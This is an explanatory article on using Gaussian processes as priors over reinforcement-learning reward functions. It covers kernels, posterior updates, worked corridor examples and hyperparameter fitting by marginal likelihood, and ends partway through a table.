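# Gaussian processes as priors over reward functions: covariance functions, hyperparameters and similarity between states

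## How a Gaussian process describes an unknown reward function

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, just as the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, is a probability distribution over numbers. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use it to estimate an unknown function from a limited number of measurements and to attach an uncertainty to each estimate. A reward function assigns each situation an agent might be in a number for how good that situation is. Measurements of an unknown reward function might be a person's ratings or the points scored in a game. They nearly always cover a small fraction of the possible situations, so estimating the reward in the others requires an assumption about which situations are similar. In a Gaussian process, that assumption is an explicit formula that anybody can inspect and change.

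The method is older than machine learning. In the early 1950s, the South African mining engineer Danie Krige noticed that blocks of ore with rich samples were poorer, on average, than the samples suggested, and corrected the estimates by mixing in the average grade of the whole deposit. The French mathematician Georges Matheron generalised this into a method for predicting the grade at one place from samples at others, and named it kriging. *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) is the textbook on the machine-learning version, and *Sparsity by Default* (Cai, 2026) still calls it the definitive reference. The textbook's chapter *Regression* traces the basic theory to Norbert Wiener and Andrey Kolmogorov in the 1940s, and mentions related work by the Danish astronomer T. N. Thiele from 1880.

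### States, rewards and returns

The terms "state", "action" and "reward" come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns how to act from numerical feedback. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define them in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step the agent is in some state and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward and enters a new state. A state can be a cell on a grid, or a list of numbers such as the joint angles and velocities of a robot arm. The numbers that describe a state are called its features. A reward is always a single number. In one of the chapter's examples, a robot collects empty soda cans in an office. It receives a reward of 1 for each can, and −3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.

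The reward function r assigns a reward r(s) to each state s, or a reward r(s, a) to each state s and action a together. If the reward is random, r is its average. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects from some moment on, usually weighted so that later rewards count for less. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ⁻¹.

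Reward and return can differ. On a five-by-five grid in the same chapter, any action in one cell gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to the bottom edge. An agent that moves at random often hits the edge and receives a reward of −1 each time, so with γ = 0.9 its expected return from that cell is only 8.8. A prior over the reward function describes beliefs about immediate rewards, such as the 10. Anyone who knows the rewards, the policy and the layout of the grid can then calculate the expected return.

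Unlike textbook problems, real problems often come without a reward function. A careless guess at one can lead to bad behaviour, because an agent maximises whatever the rewards measure. In Sutton and Barto's example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game. A designer who cannot write down the right function for every state can often still judge the rewards for a few particular states, but the agent needs rewards for every state it might reach.

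### The mean function and the kernel

A Gaussian process is a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. For an unknown reward function, the variables are the rewards r(s), one for each state s. Before any data arrive, each r(s) has its own Gaussian distribution, and the rewards of different states are correlated, so learning about the reward in one state changes the expected reward in others.

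Two functions specify a Gaussian process over rewards. The mean function m(s) is the expected reward at s. The kernel, or covariance function, k(s, s′) is the expected value of the product (r(s) − m(s)) · (r(s′) − m(s′)). The kernel is large and positive when the rewards of the two states tend to lie on the same side of their means. When s′ = s, it is the variance of the reward at that state. *Scalable Gaussian Processes* (Lin, 2025) describes the kernel as a definition of similarity or closeness, based on the idea that similar inputs should have similar outputs.

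For any n states, the mean function gives a list of n means and the kernel gives an n-by-n matrix of covariances. Together they specify an ordinary Gaussian distribution over the n rewards. Adding more states does not change the distribution over the first n. This consistency makes the method workable when there are infinitely many states, because one can ignore the states that aren't needed and still get the right answer for the others.

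A corridor makes a convenient example. Its cells lie one unit apart, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the prior mean is 0 everywhere. The kernel is the squared exponential, one choice among many:

k(s, s′) = v · exp(−(s − s′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here v is the signal variance, the prior variance of the reward at any single cell, and ℓ is the length scale, roughly the distance one has to walk before the reward can change much. Both are 1 in what follows (choosing them well is a problem of its own). The covariance between neighbouring cells is then exp(−½), or 0.61. Two cells apart it is 0.14, and three cells apart 0.01. For the first three cells the covariance matrix looks like this:

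| | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 0 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Cell 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Cell 2 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 1 |

### Learning from one cell, then from two

Suppose somebody visits cell 0 and finds a reward of exactly 1. What should they now expect at cell 1?

Under the prior, r(0) and r(1) both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.61. Any pair of jointly Gaussian variables like this can take the form

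r(1) = 0.61 · r(0) + e

where e is a Gaussian leftover, independent of r(0), with mean 0. The variance of r(1) has to come out at 1, and the first term supplies 0.61² of it, or 0.37. The leftover must supply the remaining 0.63. Now put in r(0) = 1. The reward at cell 1 has mean 0.61 and variance 0.63. The same steps for cell 2 give a mean of 0.14 and a variance of 0.98.

Those variances are large. A variance of 0.63 is a standard deviation of about 0.8, so the reward at cell 1 has about a 78% chance of being positive. At cell 2 the chance is 55%. One good cell is therefore mild evidence about its neighbour and almost no evidence about the cell after that.

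With more observations the bookkeeping needs matrices, but the idea stays the same. Write y for the list of observed rewards, K for the matrix of covariances among the observed states, and c(s) for the list of covariances between the new state s and each observed one. With a prior mean of zero and no noise, *Regression* gives the posterior, meaning the distribution after the data, as

mean at s = c(s)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

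variance at s = k(s, s) − c(s)ᵀ K⁻¹ c(s)

The first line is a sum of bumps evaluated at s, with one bump, shaped like the kernel, centred on each observed state. The heights of the bumps are K⁻¹y, which makes the sum pass exactly through the observed rewards. Multiplying by the inverse matrix accounts for overlap, so two observations at nearly the same state do not count as two separate pieces of evidence. The second line is the prior variance minus the variance that the observations explain.

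If we add a reward of −1 at cell 3, the bumps have heights 1.011 and −1.011. These are close to the rewards themselves because the rewards at cells 0 and 3 are nearly uncorrelated under this kernel. At cell 1, the first bump contributes 0.61 and the second subtracts 0.14, so the mean falls from 0.61 to about 0.48. The mean at cell 2 falls further, from about 0.14 to −0.48.

| Cell | Mean and variance after r(0) = 1 | Mean and variance after r(3) = −1 as well | The same two rewards, independent prior |
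|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0.61, 0.63 | 0.48, 0.62 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0.14, 0.98 | −0.48, 0.62 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 0.01, 1.00 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| 4 | 0.00, 1.00 | −0.61, 0.63 | 0, 1 |
| 5 | 0.00, 1.00 | −0.14, 0.98 | 0, 1 |

The table does not show the posterior covariances between cells. The posterior is itself a Gaussian process, and its covariances can differ a lot from the prior ones. For example, the covariance between cells −1 and 1, on either side of cell 0, is +0.14 before any data and −0.23 after the visit to cell 0. The sign flips because the function is smooth and has to pass through a fixed value at cell 0, so if it is above that value on one side, it tends to be below it on the other. Such covariances matter whenever rewards are added up into a return. Lin counts the ability to predict many values jointly as the main difference between Gaussian process regression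 and most other methods, which at best give a separate error bar for each output. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contains a proof that the posterior is still a Gaussian process when the observation is a weighted sum of the rewards of several states instead of a single reward.

### Noisy observations

Observed rewards are noisy because people often rate the same state differently each time and sensors drift. The usual model treats each observation as the true reward plus an independent Gaussian error with variance σ², the noise variance. The only change to the formulas is that the matrix K becomes K + σ²I, where I is the identity matrix, which adds σ² to each diagonal entry.

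If the noise variance in the corridor is 0.25 and the one observation at cell 0 is again 1, the posterior mean there is 0.8 instead of 1, with a variance of 0.2, because part of that reading was probably noise. At cell 1, the mean drops from 0.61 to 0.49 and the variance rises from 0.63 to 0.71. These figures describe the true reward, so predicting the next noisy rating requires adding another 0.25 to the variance.

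Reinforcement-learning theorists mostly use this noisy version. *Online Learning in Kernelized Markov Decision Processes* (2018) puts a Gaussian process prior on the average reward of every state-action pair and uses the same posterior mean formula. The kernel therefore has to express how similar two actions are, as well as two states. *No-Regret Thompson Sampling for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2025) uses a Gaussian process with several outputs, which can model the unknown rewards and the unknown transitions between states together.

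### What an independent prior would miss

The last column of the corridor table shows the results when each cell keeps its prior mean of 0 and variance of 1, but the covariance between different cells is set to 0. The same formulas apply, but every entry of c(s) is now 0 for an unvisited cell. Its mean therefore stays at 0 and its variance at 1 no matter what the agent observes elsewhere, even after it has visited the other 99 cells of a 100-cell corridor.

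*Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) extends a theory of uncertain returns to unknown rewards by assuming that rewards at different states are independent. This makes the expected return from the next state independent of the reward at the current one, which keeps the mathematics tractable. The assumption probably does little harm on a small grid that the agent can cover completely. But where states are lists of continuous measurements, the agent may never meet exactly the same state twice, and then independence prevents it from learning anything useful. A squared exponential kernel with a short enough length scale also makes rewards at different states nearly independent. At ℓ = 0.3, neighbouring cells in the corridor have a covariance of only 0.004.

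Sharing information also has a drawback, because neighbouring states may not be alike. In Sutton and Barto's grid, the cell directly below the rich one gives a reward of 0 for every action. After one observation of 10 at the rich cell, a Gaussian process with the corridor's kernel would wrongly predict a reward of about 6.1 for the unvisited cell below. (The signal variance does not affect this prediction, because it cancels out of the mean when there is no noise.)

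### Far from the data

So far the prior mean has been zero. With a general mean function, one applies the same formulas to the differences between the observed rewards and their prior means, and then adds m(s) back at the end:

mean at s = m(s) + c(s)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

where the last m is the list of prior means at the observed states. The variance formula does not change, apart from the noise term. Far from every observation, a kernel like the squared exponential gives covariances close to 0, the correction vanishes, and what remains is the prior: mean m(s), variance v.

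Suppose the designer of the corridor thinks most cells are mildly bad and sets the prior mean to −0.5. A noise-free reward of 1 at cell 0 is then 1.5 above the prior mean. The prediction at cell 1 is −0.5 + 0.61 × 1.5, or 0.41. The prediction falls to −0.30 at cell 2 and is back to −0.5 by cell 5.

Rasmussen and Williams do not regard a zero mean as a drastic limitation, since the posterior mean can move away from zero wherever there are data. But a zero mean can still bias a reward function. Sutton and Barto describe a common way to train a robot to leave a maze, which is to give it a reward of −1 for every step until it gets out. A Gaussian process with mean zero would learn −1 around the cells it has seen and predict 0 everywhere else, so unexplored passages would always look better than explored ones. This may be useful during learning, because it encourages the agent to explore. If the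 designer later treats the posterior mean as the finished reward function, however, the agent still has an incentive to seek out unexplored passages. Subtracting the average of the observed rewards before fitting removes this bias. *Regression* also describes a more flexible remedy for when a fixed mean is hard to specify, which is to write the mean as a simple function, such as a straight line, and infer its coefficients from the same data.

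### Why surprises do not widen the error bars

The variance formula uses the locations of the observations but not the observed rewards y. If the reward observed at cell 3 had been +1 instead of −1, the mean at cell 1 would have risen to 0.73 instead of falling to 0.48, but the variance would still have been 0.62.

The two-cell calculation explains this. In r(1) = 0.61 · r(0) + e, the leftover e is independent of r(0), so its spread is the same whatever r(0) is. The same argument holds with many observations. The difference between r(s) and its best linear prediction from the data has zero covariance with the data. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance implies independence, so the observed values can shift the centre of the distribution, but its width depends only on which states were observed.

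A Gaussian process helps an agent plan because the agent can calculate, before visiting a cell, how much the visit would reduce its uncertainty about every other cell. The visit cannot increase that uncertainty, which is not true of Bayesian models in general.

The variance does not depend on the observed reward, so the prediction can be overconfident when the prior is wrong. Suppose the reward at cell 0 had been 10, which is ten standard deviations from the prior mean. A person would conclude that something was wrong with the prior, but the formula gives cell 1 a mean of 6.1 and the same variance of 0.63 as before. If the reward at cell 1 were actually 0, like that of the cell in Sutton and Barto's grid, it would be more than seven standard deviations from the prediction.

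The result holds when the hyperparameters (the adjustable numbers v, ℓ and σ²) stay fixed and the noise is Gaussian. If the analyst re-estimates the hyperparameters from the observed rewards, a reading of 10 will increase the signal variance and widen the error bars. When the data are choices between options instead of numbers, the posterior is not exactly Gaussian, and its spread can depend on which option the person chose.

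### The cost of exact answers

The amount of computation depends mainly on n, the number of observations, and hardly at all on the number of states. With two observations, the matrix to invert is two by two, even if the corridor has a million cells.

In practice, software factorises K + σ²I into a triangular matrix times its own transpose (the Cholesky factorisation), which is faster and numerically safer than inverting it directly. The procedure works through the n columns one at a time and updates a block of up to n by n numbers at each column, so the total work grows with the cube of n. After that, each new prediction takes much less computation. For 5,000 observations, Cai calculates that one factorisation takes about 40 billion arithmetic operations and 200 megabytes of memory. Doubling the observations multiplies the work by eight and the memory by four. At 100,000 observations, the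 exact calculation is impractical on ordinary hardware. Cai's rule of thumb is that exact computation is fine up to a few thousand points.

That limit is high enough when a person supplies the rewards one rating at a time, but very low when an agent logs a reward at every step. In 2006, Rasmussen and Williams had 44,484 training examples from a robot arm and used an approximation built on a subset of 4,096. Many later approximations represent the full data with a small set of inducing points. Lin keeps the exact model but replaces the factorisation with iterative solvers, which approach the answer step by step, and uses additional matrix structure to apply them to data sets of up to five million examples.

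## Covariance functions and what each assumes about similar states

In the corridor, the kernel compared cells by their positions, but a kernel can compare states by any features the designer supplies. States with identical features get identical predictions, whichever kernel is used. Suppose the designer of Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot describes each state by battery level alone. Having a full battery in a room full of cans then counts as the same state as having a full battery in an empty hallway, so after observing a high reward in the room, the model also predicts a high reward in the hallway.

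Lists of numbers are the simplest inputs for a kernel, but kernels also exist for the nodes of a graph, images and features that a neural network has learned. Duvenaud writes in *The Kernel Cookbook* that some Gaussian process packages deliberately have no default kernel, because the kernel determines almost everything about how the model generalises and the user knows the problem best.

### Why some similarity tables are impossible

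Why not just write down how similar the states are? Suppose a designer decides that neighbouring cells of the corridor should have a correlation of 0.9, and that cells further apart should have none:

| | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cell 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Cell 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

No three random rewards can have these covariances, even though each entry looks reasonable. The variance of r(0) − r(1) + r(2) would be the sum of the three variances minus twice 0.9 for each neighbouring pair, or 3 − 1.8 − 1.8 = −0.6, and a variance cannot be negative. After visits to cells 0 and 2, the posterior formula also gives cell 1 a negative variance, 1 − 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.62.

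A valid kernel has to be symmetric and positive semidefinite. This means that for any finite set of states s₁, …, sₙ and any weights w₁, …, wₙ,

Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ k(sᵢ, sⱼ) ≥ 0

The left-hand side is the variance of the weighted sum w₁r(s₁) + … + wₙr(sₙ), so the condition is that no such sum has a negative variance. Equivalently, no covariance matrix built from the kernel has a negative eigenvalue.

If both neighbouring correlations are 0.9, the correlation between cells 0 and 2 must be at least 0.62. If the designer sets it to 0, the neighbouring correlations can be at most 0.71. In a longer corridor where only neighbours are correlated, this limit falls towards 0.5. Such violations are hard to spot by eye. Rasmussen and Williams mention a published example, the "sigmoid" kernel tanh(a + b x·x′), which is never positive semidefinite. Most designers therefore start from kernels already proved valid.

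### The distance that a kernel implies

A covariance is hard to judge by itself. Is 0.61 a lot? It helps to convert the kernel into a distance between two states:

d(s, s′) = √( k(s, s) + k(s′, s′) − 2k(s, s′) )

Flynn, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control*, call this the natural distance. They assume the reward is known and use the distance for an unknown function that predicts the next state, but it applies to any Gaussian process. With a prior mean of zero, the difference r(s) − r(s′) also has mean zero. Its variance is the sum of the two rewards' variances minus twice their covariance, which is the expression under the square root. The distance is therefore the standard deviation of the difference, in the same units as the rewards.

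In the corridor, the distance by this measure is 0.89 between neighbouring cells, 1.32 between cells two steps apart, and 1.41 between cells three steps apart. After that it hardly changes, because it cannot exceed √2 when both variances are 1 and the covariance is not negative. Under this kernel, cells five steps and 100 steps from cell 0 are therefore almost the same distance from it. Multiplying the signal variance by 4 doubles every distance and leaves the correlations unchanged.

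The distance also shows what was wrong with the designer's table. The table's values put cell 1 0.45 from each neighbour but the neighbours 1.41 from each other, so a route through cell 1 would have length 0.90 and be shorter than the direct one, which is impossible.

### The standard kernels

In the table, d is now the ordinary distance between the features of two states, and x·x′ is the sum of the products of their features. The other letters are hyperparameters.

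| Kernel | Formula | Typical sample functions | What it assumes about rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | v · exp(−d²/2ℓ²) | Rounded hills and valleys | Rewards change gradually, without kinks |
| Matérn 5/2 | v · (1 + √5d/ℓ + 5d²/3ℓ²) · exp(−√5d/ℓ) | Smooth curves with less regular bends | Slope and curvature exist but can vary quickly |
| Matérn 3/2 | v · (1 + √3d/ℓ) · exp(−√3d/ℓ) | Curves that can bend sharply | Rewards have a slope, which can turn abruptly |
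| Matérn 1/2 (exponential) | v · exp(−d/ℓ) | Jagged lines, like a share price | Nearby rewards are close, but the local trend is no guide |
| Linear | σ_w² x·x′ + σ_b² | Straight lines or flat planes | Each unit of a feature is worth a fixed amount |
| Constant | σ₀² | Horizontal lines | All states have the same unknown reward |
| Independent (delta) | v if the states are the same, otherwise 0 | Unconnected points | One state's reward is no evidence about another's |

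The squared exponential is the most common choice. Its sample functions have derivatives of every order. Along a line, they cross zero from below once every 2πℓ units on average, where ℓ is the length scale, so in a 100-cell corridor with ℓ = 1 the reward would turn from negative to positive about 16 times. Duvenaud's rule of thumb is that one usually can't extrapolate more than a length scale beyond the data.

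Rasmussen and Williams report that the statistician Michael Stein considers such smoothness unrealistic for many physical processes and recommends the Matérn family instead. The number in a Matérn kernel's name, ν, controls the smoothness: a sample function has k mean-square derivatives if ν is greater than k. As ν grows, the kernel approaches the squared exponential. Rasmussen and Williams suggest that 3/2 and 5/2 are probably the most useful values for machine learning, because functions with ν = 1/2 are very rough, and values of 7/2 and above are hard to tell apart with limited, noisy data. With ℓ = 1, the Matérn 3/2 kernel gives neighbouring cells a correlation of 0.48, against 0.61 for the squared exponential. For cells three apart, the Matérn correlation is higher, at 0.03 against 0.01.

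The constant kernel is of little use alone, since a single noise-free observation would determine the reward of every state. Added to another kernel, it represents uncertainty about the general level of the rewards. This is another way to reduce the zero-mean bias in the maze, where every step had a reward of −1. With a constant kernel of variance 1 added to a squared exponential with v = 1, nine widely separated observations of −1 lower the prediction for a distant passage to −0.9.

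The independent kernel also describes measurement noise. Lecture slides from Columbia University represent noise as a second Gaussian process with a delta kernel, added to the function of interest. For rewards, the modeler has to decide whether the independent term belongs to each measurement or to each state. Independent measurement errors average out over repeated visits to a state, but repeated visits confirm a state's offset because it is part of the true reward.

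### Rewards that are linear in the features

Many designers write a reward as a weighted sum of features, such as so much per can and so much per unit of battery charge. This is a Gaussian process too, if the weights have a Gaussian prior. University of Edinburgh's *Gaussian Processes and Kernels*, a set of course notes, gives the derivation. Let

r(s) = w₁x₁ + … + w_D x_D + b

where x₁, …, x_D are the features of s. The weights are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance σ_w², and b is another with variance σ_b². Every reward is a sum of the same few Gaussian variables with different multipliers, so the rewards of any set of states are jointly Gaussian. To get the covariance of r(s) and r(s′), multiply the two sums and take the average. Products of different weights average to zero. Each wᵢ² averages to σ_w² and b² to σ_b², which leaves

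k(s, s′) = σ_w² (x₁x′₁ + … + x_D x′_D) + σ_b²

Under a linear kernel, the similarity between two states depends little on how close they are. The rewards at cells 1 and 100 are strongly correlated because the same weight multiplies both positions. The prior variance of the reward also grows with the square of the distance from the origin.

A linear model learns quickly, but its predictions stay linear in the features whatever the data. With D features, D + 1 noise-free observations in general position determine the reward everywhere. Given rewards of 1 at cell 0 and −1 at cell 3, the model predicts 0.33 at cell 1 and −65.7 at cell 100, both with zero variance. A Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel would return to its prior mean long before cell 100.

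Rasmussen and Williams derive the squared exponential kernel from a linear model whose features are infinitely many bell-shaped functions, centred all along the line, each with its own random weight. No finite number of observations can determine all those weights.

### A length scale for each feature

Features rarely matter equally. Automatic relevance determination (ARD) gives each feature its own length scale. For the squared exponential kernel,

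k(s, s′) = v · exp( −½ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / ℓᵢ² )

Suppose each cell of the corridor also has a brightness. Two states at the same position whose brightness differs by 1 have a correlation of 0.61 if the length scale for brightness is 1, and 0.995 if it is 10. As that length scale approaches infinity, the effect of brightness on the kernel approaches zero. Notes from the Max Planck Institute for Astronomy therefore treat the inverse of a length scale as a measure of the feature's relevance. This measure also depends on the feature's units. Recording position in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its length scale by 100 without making position any less relevant.

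Automatic relevance determination (ARD) is "automatic" because it estimates the length scales from data. It gives each feature its own length scale, so it cannot express the assumption that only the difference between two features matters. Rasmussen and Williams describe a more general version that replaces the separate length scales with a matrix, which can pick out such combinations.

### Adding and multiplying kernels

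The sum of two valid kernels is valid because it is the covariance of the sum of two independent random functions with those kernels. The product is also valid because it is the covariance of the product of those functions. The product of the functions isn't usually Gaussian, but there is a Gaussian process with the same covariance. Duvenaud compares a sum of kernels to "or", since it is large if either kernel is large, and a product to "and", since it is large only if both are.

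The choice matters when rewards depend on actions as well as states. Take the squared exponential kernel for the robot's position in the corridor, and for its actions, searching and waiting, a kernel that is 1 for the same action and 0 for different ones. The robot searches at cell 0 and gets a reward of 1. The predictions for other state-action pairs are:

| State and action | Product of the kernels | Sum of the kernels |
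|---|---|---|
| Search at cell 1 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Wait at cell 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Wait at cell 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

With the product, two pairs are similar only if both their positions and their actions are similar, so the robot learns nothing about waiting from one search. The sum corresponds to a reward of the form f(s) + g(a). The robot then learns about all four combinations at once, but the advantage of searching over waiting has to be the same at every cell. That is a poor assumption if some cells contain cans and others are empty. The sum is still useful in practice because the posterior also splits into state and action parts, so a designer can check how much each contributes to a predicted reward.

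Krause and Ong (2011), in *Contextual Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, combined kernels for situations and actions in this way and tested the approach on vaccine design and sensor management. *Online Learning in Kernelized Markov Decision Processes* extends the construction to reinforcement learning and shows how much easier a sum is to learn than a product. Its bounds on regret, the reward lost by not knowing the best policy from the start, depend on how much T observations can reveal about the unknown function. For a squared exponential kernel on D features, this quantity grows no faster than (ln T) to the power D, up to smaller factors. With four state features and two action features, the exponent is 4 for the sum of a state kernel and an action kernel, and 6 for their product, which is a single squared exponential kernel on all six features.

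### Kernels for known symmetries

Sometimes a designer knows that two states must have the same reward even though their features differ. If the corridor is a mirror image of itself around cell 0, cells −3 and 3 should have equal rewards. Averaging the original kernel over the reflection achieves this:

k_sym(s, s′) = ½ ( k(s, s′) + k(−s, s′) )

Replacing s with −s only swaps the two terms. The kernel distance between cells −3 and 3 is therefore 0, and a visit to one also gives the reward of the other. The prior variance, however, is no longer the same everywhere. With the corridor's kernel, it is 1 at cell 0, 0.57 at cell 1 and close to 0.5 further out. Dividing k_sym(s, s′) by the square root of k_sym(s, s) · k_sym(s′, s′) restores a variance of 1 at every cell and preserves the symmetry.

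Cioba, Kayal and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Using Known Invariances*, apply the same idea to any finite group G of rotations, reflections and similar transformations that preserve distances:

k_G(z, z′) = (1/|G|) Σ k(g(z), z′)

where z is a state and action together, |G| is the number of transformations, and the sum runs over every g in G. The action has to change along with the state. If somebody turns a map by 90 degrees, "up" on the old map becomes "left" on the new one.

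Their main test was a version of Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal without falling into holes. The state listed the coordinates of the agent, the goal and four holes. In each episode, the agent faced one of the eight rotated or reflected versions of the same layout. The researchers did not model the reward alone. They used the kernel to predict action values, meaning the immediate reward plus the best return expected afterwards, and this requires the transitions between states to be symmetric as well. They compared an ordinary squared exponential kernel with its invariant version, choosing the best of three length scales for each. At the best setting for exploration, the cumulative returns were approximately:

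| Episodes | Ordinary kernel | Invariant kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 22 | 42 |
| 500 | 77 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 318 | 500 |
| 1,500 | 779 | 964 |

The invariant agent gained its advantage early, and over the last 500 episodes the two agents gained almost the same amount (461 and 464), so the symmetry mainly saved the agent from learning the same layout eight times. With a much larger exploration bonus for uncertain actions, both agents did badly, and the invariant one finished behind (86 against 123 at the largest bonus). The invariant kernel did perform better in a harder version with a new random layout in every episode, and in a task of placing eight components on a grid.

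Cioba and colleagues assume exact symmetries that the designer knows in advance, and leave approximate ones to future work. If a draught made one end of the corridor slightly worse, k_sym would still force the two ends to have equal rewards, regardless of the data. The sum of two kernels is always a valid kernel, so a small ordinary kernel could be added to k_sym to allow such differences.

### A cliff in the corridor

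This example shows how much the smoothness assumption matters when it is false. Cell 2 is ordinary floor with a reward of 0, and cell 3 is over the edge of a cliff with a reward of −10. The observations are noise-free, the prior mean is 0 and ℓ = 1. The table gives the predicted reward at an unvisited cell under four kernels.

| Prediction | Squared exponential | Matérn 5/2 | Matérn 3/2 | Matérn 1/2 |
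|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, after visits to cells 2 and 3 | 3.68 | 1.87 | 1.23 | 0 |
| Cell 0, after visits to cells 1 (reward 0), 2 and 3 | −2.23 | −0.57 | −0.23 | 0 |
| Cell 4, after visits to cells 2 and 3 | −8.30 | −6.22 | −5.43 | −3.68 |

The first row is the most worrying because the squared exponential kernel makes cell 1 look like the best place in the corridor, even though the agent has never seen a positive reward. A very smooth function that drops steeply between cells 2 and 3 was probably already falling before cell 2, and was therefore higher at cell 1. A visit to cell 1 corrects that error and creates a smaller one of the opposite sign at cell 0. Duvenaud calls this effect "ringing". It is much weaker with the Matérn 3/2 kernel and absent with Matérn 1/2, where only the nearest observation on each side affects a prediction.

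A signal variance of 100 makes a reward of −10 unremarkable. With that variance, the squared exponential kernel gives a standard deviation of 7.4 at cell 1, so a true reward of 0 is well within the error bars. An agent that plans with the posterior mean alone would still walk towards cell 1.

Whether a rougher covariance function predicts better depends on the terrain. The squared exponential prediction of −8.30 for cell 4 is the best in the table if the ground stays low beyond the edge and cell 4 also has a reward of −10, but the worst if cell 3 is a narrow pit with ordinary floor on the other side.

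Changing the length scale does not solve the problem either. At ℓ = 2, the squared exponential prediction for cell 1 rises to 7.8. At ℓ = 0.3, the ringing disappears, but the prediction for cell 4 is −0.04, which gives the agent practically no warning about the next cell. Duvenaud points out that a single rough spot can force a short length scale on the whole function and ruin predictions in the smooth parts. Shrinking ℓ only near the edge requires a different formula, because putting a varying ℓ(s) into the usual one generally breaks positive semidefiniteness. Rasmussen and Williams give a corrected formula by Mark Gibbs that keeps the kernel valid. Another option is to warp the features by stretching the position axis around the edge before applying an ordinary kernel.

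A better feature can do more than any of these. Suppose a sensor reports whether each cell is floor (0) or over the edge (1), and the designer adds this to the squared exponential kernel as a second feature with a length scale of 0.5. The correlation between cells 2 and 3 drops from 0.61 to 0.08, and the prediction for cell 1 falls from 3.68 to 0.32. The prediction for cell 4 is now −6.1 if the sensor reports that it is also over the edge, and −0.7 if it reports floor.

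## How the hyperparameters are set

In the cliff example, changing the length scale from 1 to 2 or 0.3 gave very different predictions from the same two observations. A designer can choose hyperparameters like this one by hand, estimate them from the observed rewards, or combine the two methods.

### What each number changes

This example uses the corridor again, with one noisy reading of 1 at cell 0, a prior mean of 0, ℓ = 1, v = 1 and σ² = 0.25. Each row of the table changes one of these numbers.

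| Change | Mean and variance at cell 0 | Mean and variance at cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.49, 0.71 |
| Length scale ℓ = 2 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.71, 0.38 |
| Signal variance v = 4 | 0.94, 0.24 | 0.57, 2.62 |
| Noise variance σ² = 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.82 |

The length scale controls how much a reading at one cell affects the estimates for other cells. Changing it has no effect on the estimate at the visited cell but a large effect on the estimate for the adjacent one. A higher signal variance makes large rewards less surprising, so the model attributes more of the reading to the true reward, but it is also much less certain about unvisited cells. A higher noise variance reduces the reading's effect on the estimates for all cells. For a given length scale, the posterior means depend only on the ratio of v to σ². If both are multiplied by 4, the means stay the same and the posterior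 variances quadruple.

### The marginal likelihood

The most common way to estimate these numbers is to calculate how probable the observed rewards are under each setting. Under the prior, the true rewards and the noise are both Gaussian, so the list of observations y is Gaussian too, with mean m and covariance matrix C = K + σ²I. Its density is

p(y) = (2π)^(−n/2) · |C|^(−1/2) · exp( −½ (y − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − m) )

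where |C| is the determinant of C. This is the marginal likelihood. "Marginal" means that it averages over all the reward functions the prior allows. Taking logarithms, as LMU's *Introduction to Machine Learning* does in its slides on training a Gaussian process, leaves three terms:

log p(y) = −½ (y − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − m) − ½ log |C| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term measures data fit. It is close to zero when the rewards are typical of the prior, and very negative when, for example, two neighbouring cells that should be alike have opposite rewards. The second term is a complexity penalty that depends on the visited states but not on their rewards. When the determinant is large, the prior spreads its probability over many possible data sets and leaves less for each one. Shortening the length scale or raising the signal variance increases the determinant. The third term is the same for every setting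 of the hyperparameters.

We can also compute the log marginal likelihood by predicting the rewards one at a time and adding up the log densities that the predictions gave to the observed rewards. The Gaussian process predicts the first reward from the prior, the second from the first, the third from the first two, and so on. A hyperparameter setting scores well if its predictions are confident and accurate.

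Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, calls this an automatic Occam's razor that avoids overfitting, which is too optimistic for small data sets. Mohammed and Cawley, in *Over-Fitting in Model Selection with Gaussian Process Regression*, point out that the marginal likelihood comes from a finite sample, so it contains random noise that an optimiser can fit. The risk grows with the number of hyperparameters.

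Each setting the optimiser tries requires a new Cholesky factorisation, which also supplies the determinant, so fitting takes far more computation than a single prediction. When the data are choices or demonstrations instead of noisy ratings, the average over reward functions usually has no closed form, so the analyst has to approximate it.

### Two cells, two pairs of rewards

Suppose we observe the rewards of cells 0 and 1 without noise, the prior mean is 0 and v = 1. The prior correlation between the two cells is ρ = exp(−1/(2ℓ²)). The complexity term, including its minus sign, is −½ log(1 − ρ²), and the constant is −1.84. The data-fit term is −1/(1 − ρ) for rewards of 1 and −1, and −1/(1 + ρ) for rewards of 1 and 1.

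| ℓ | Complexity term | Data fit for (1, −1) | Total for (1, −1) | Data fit for (1, 1) | Total for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | −1.16 | −2.99 | −0.88 | −2.71 |
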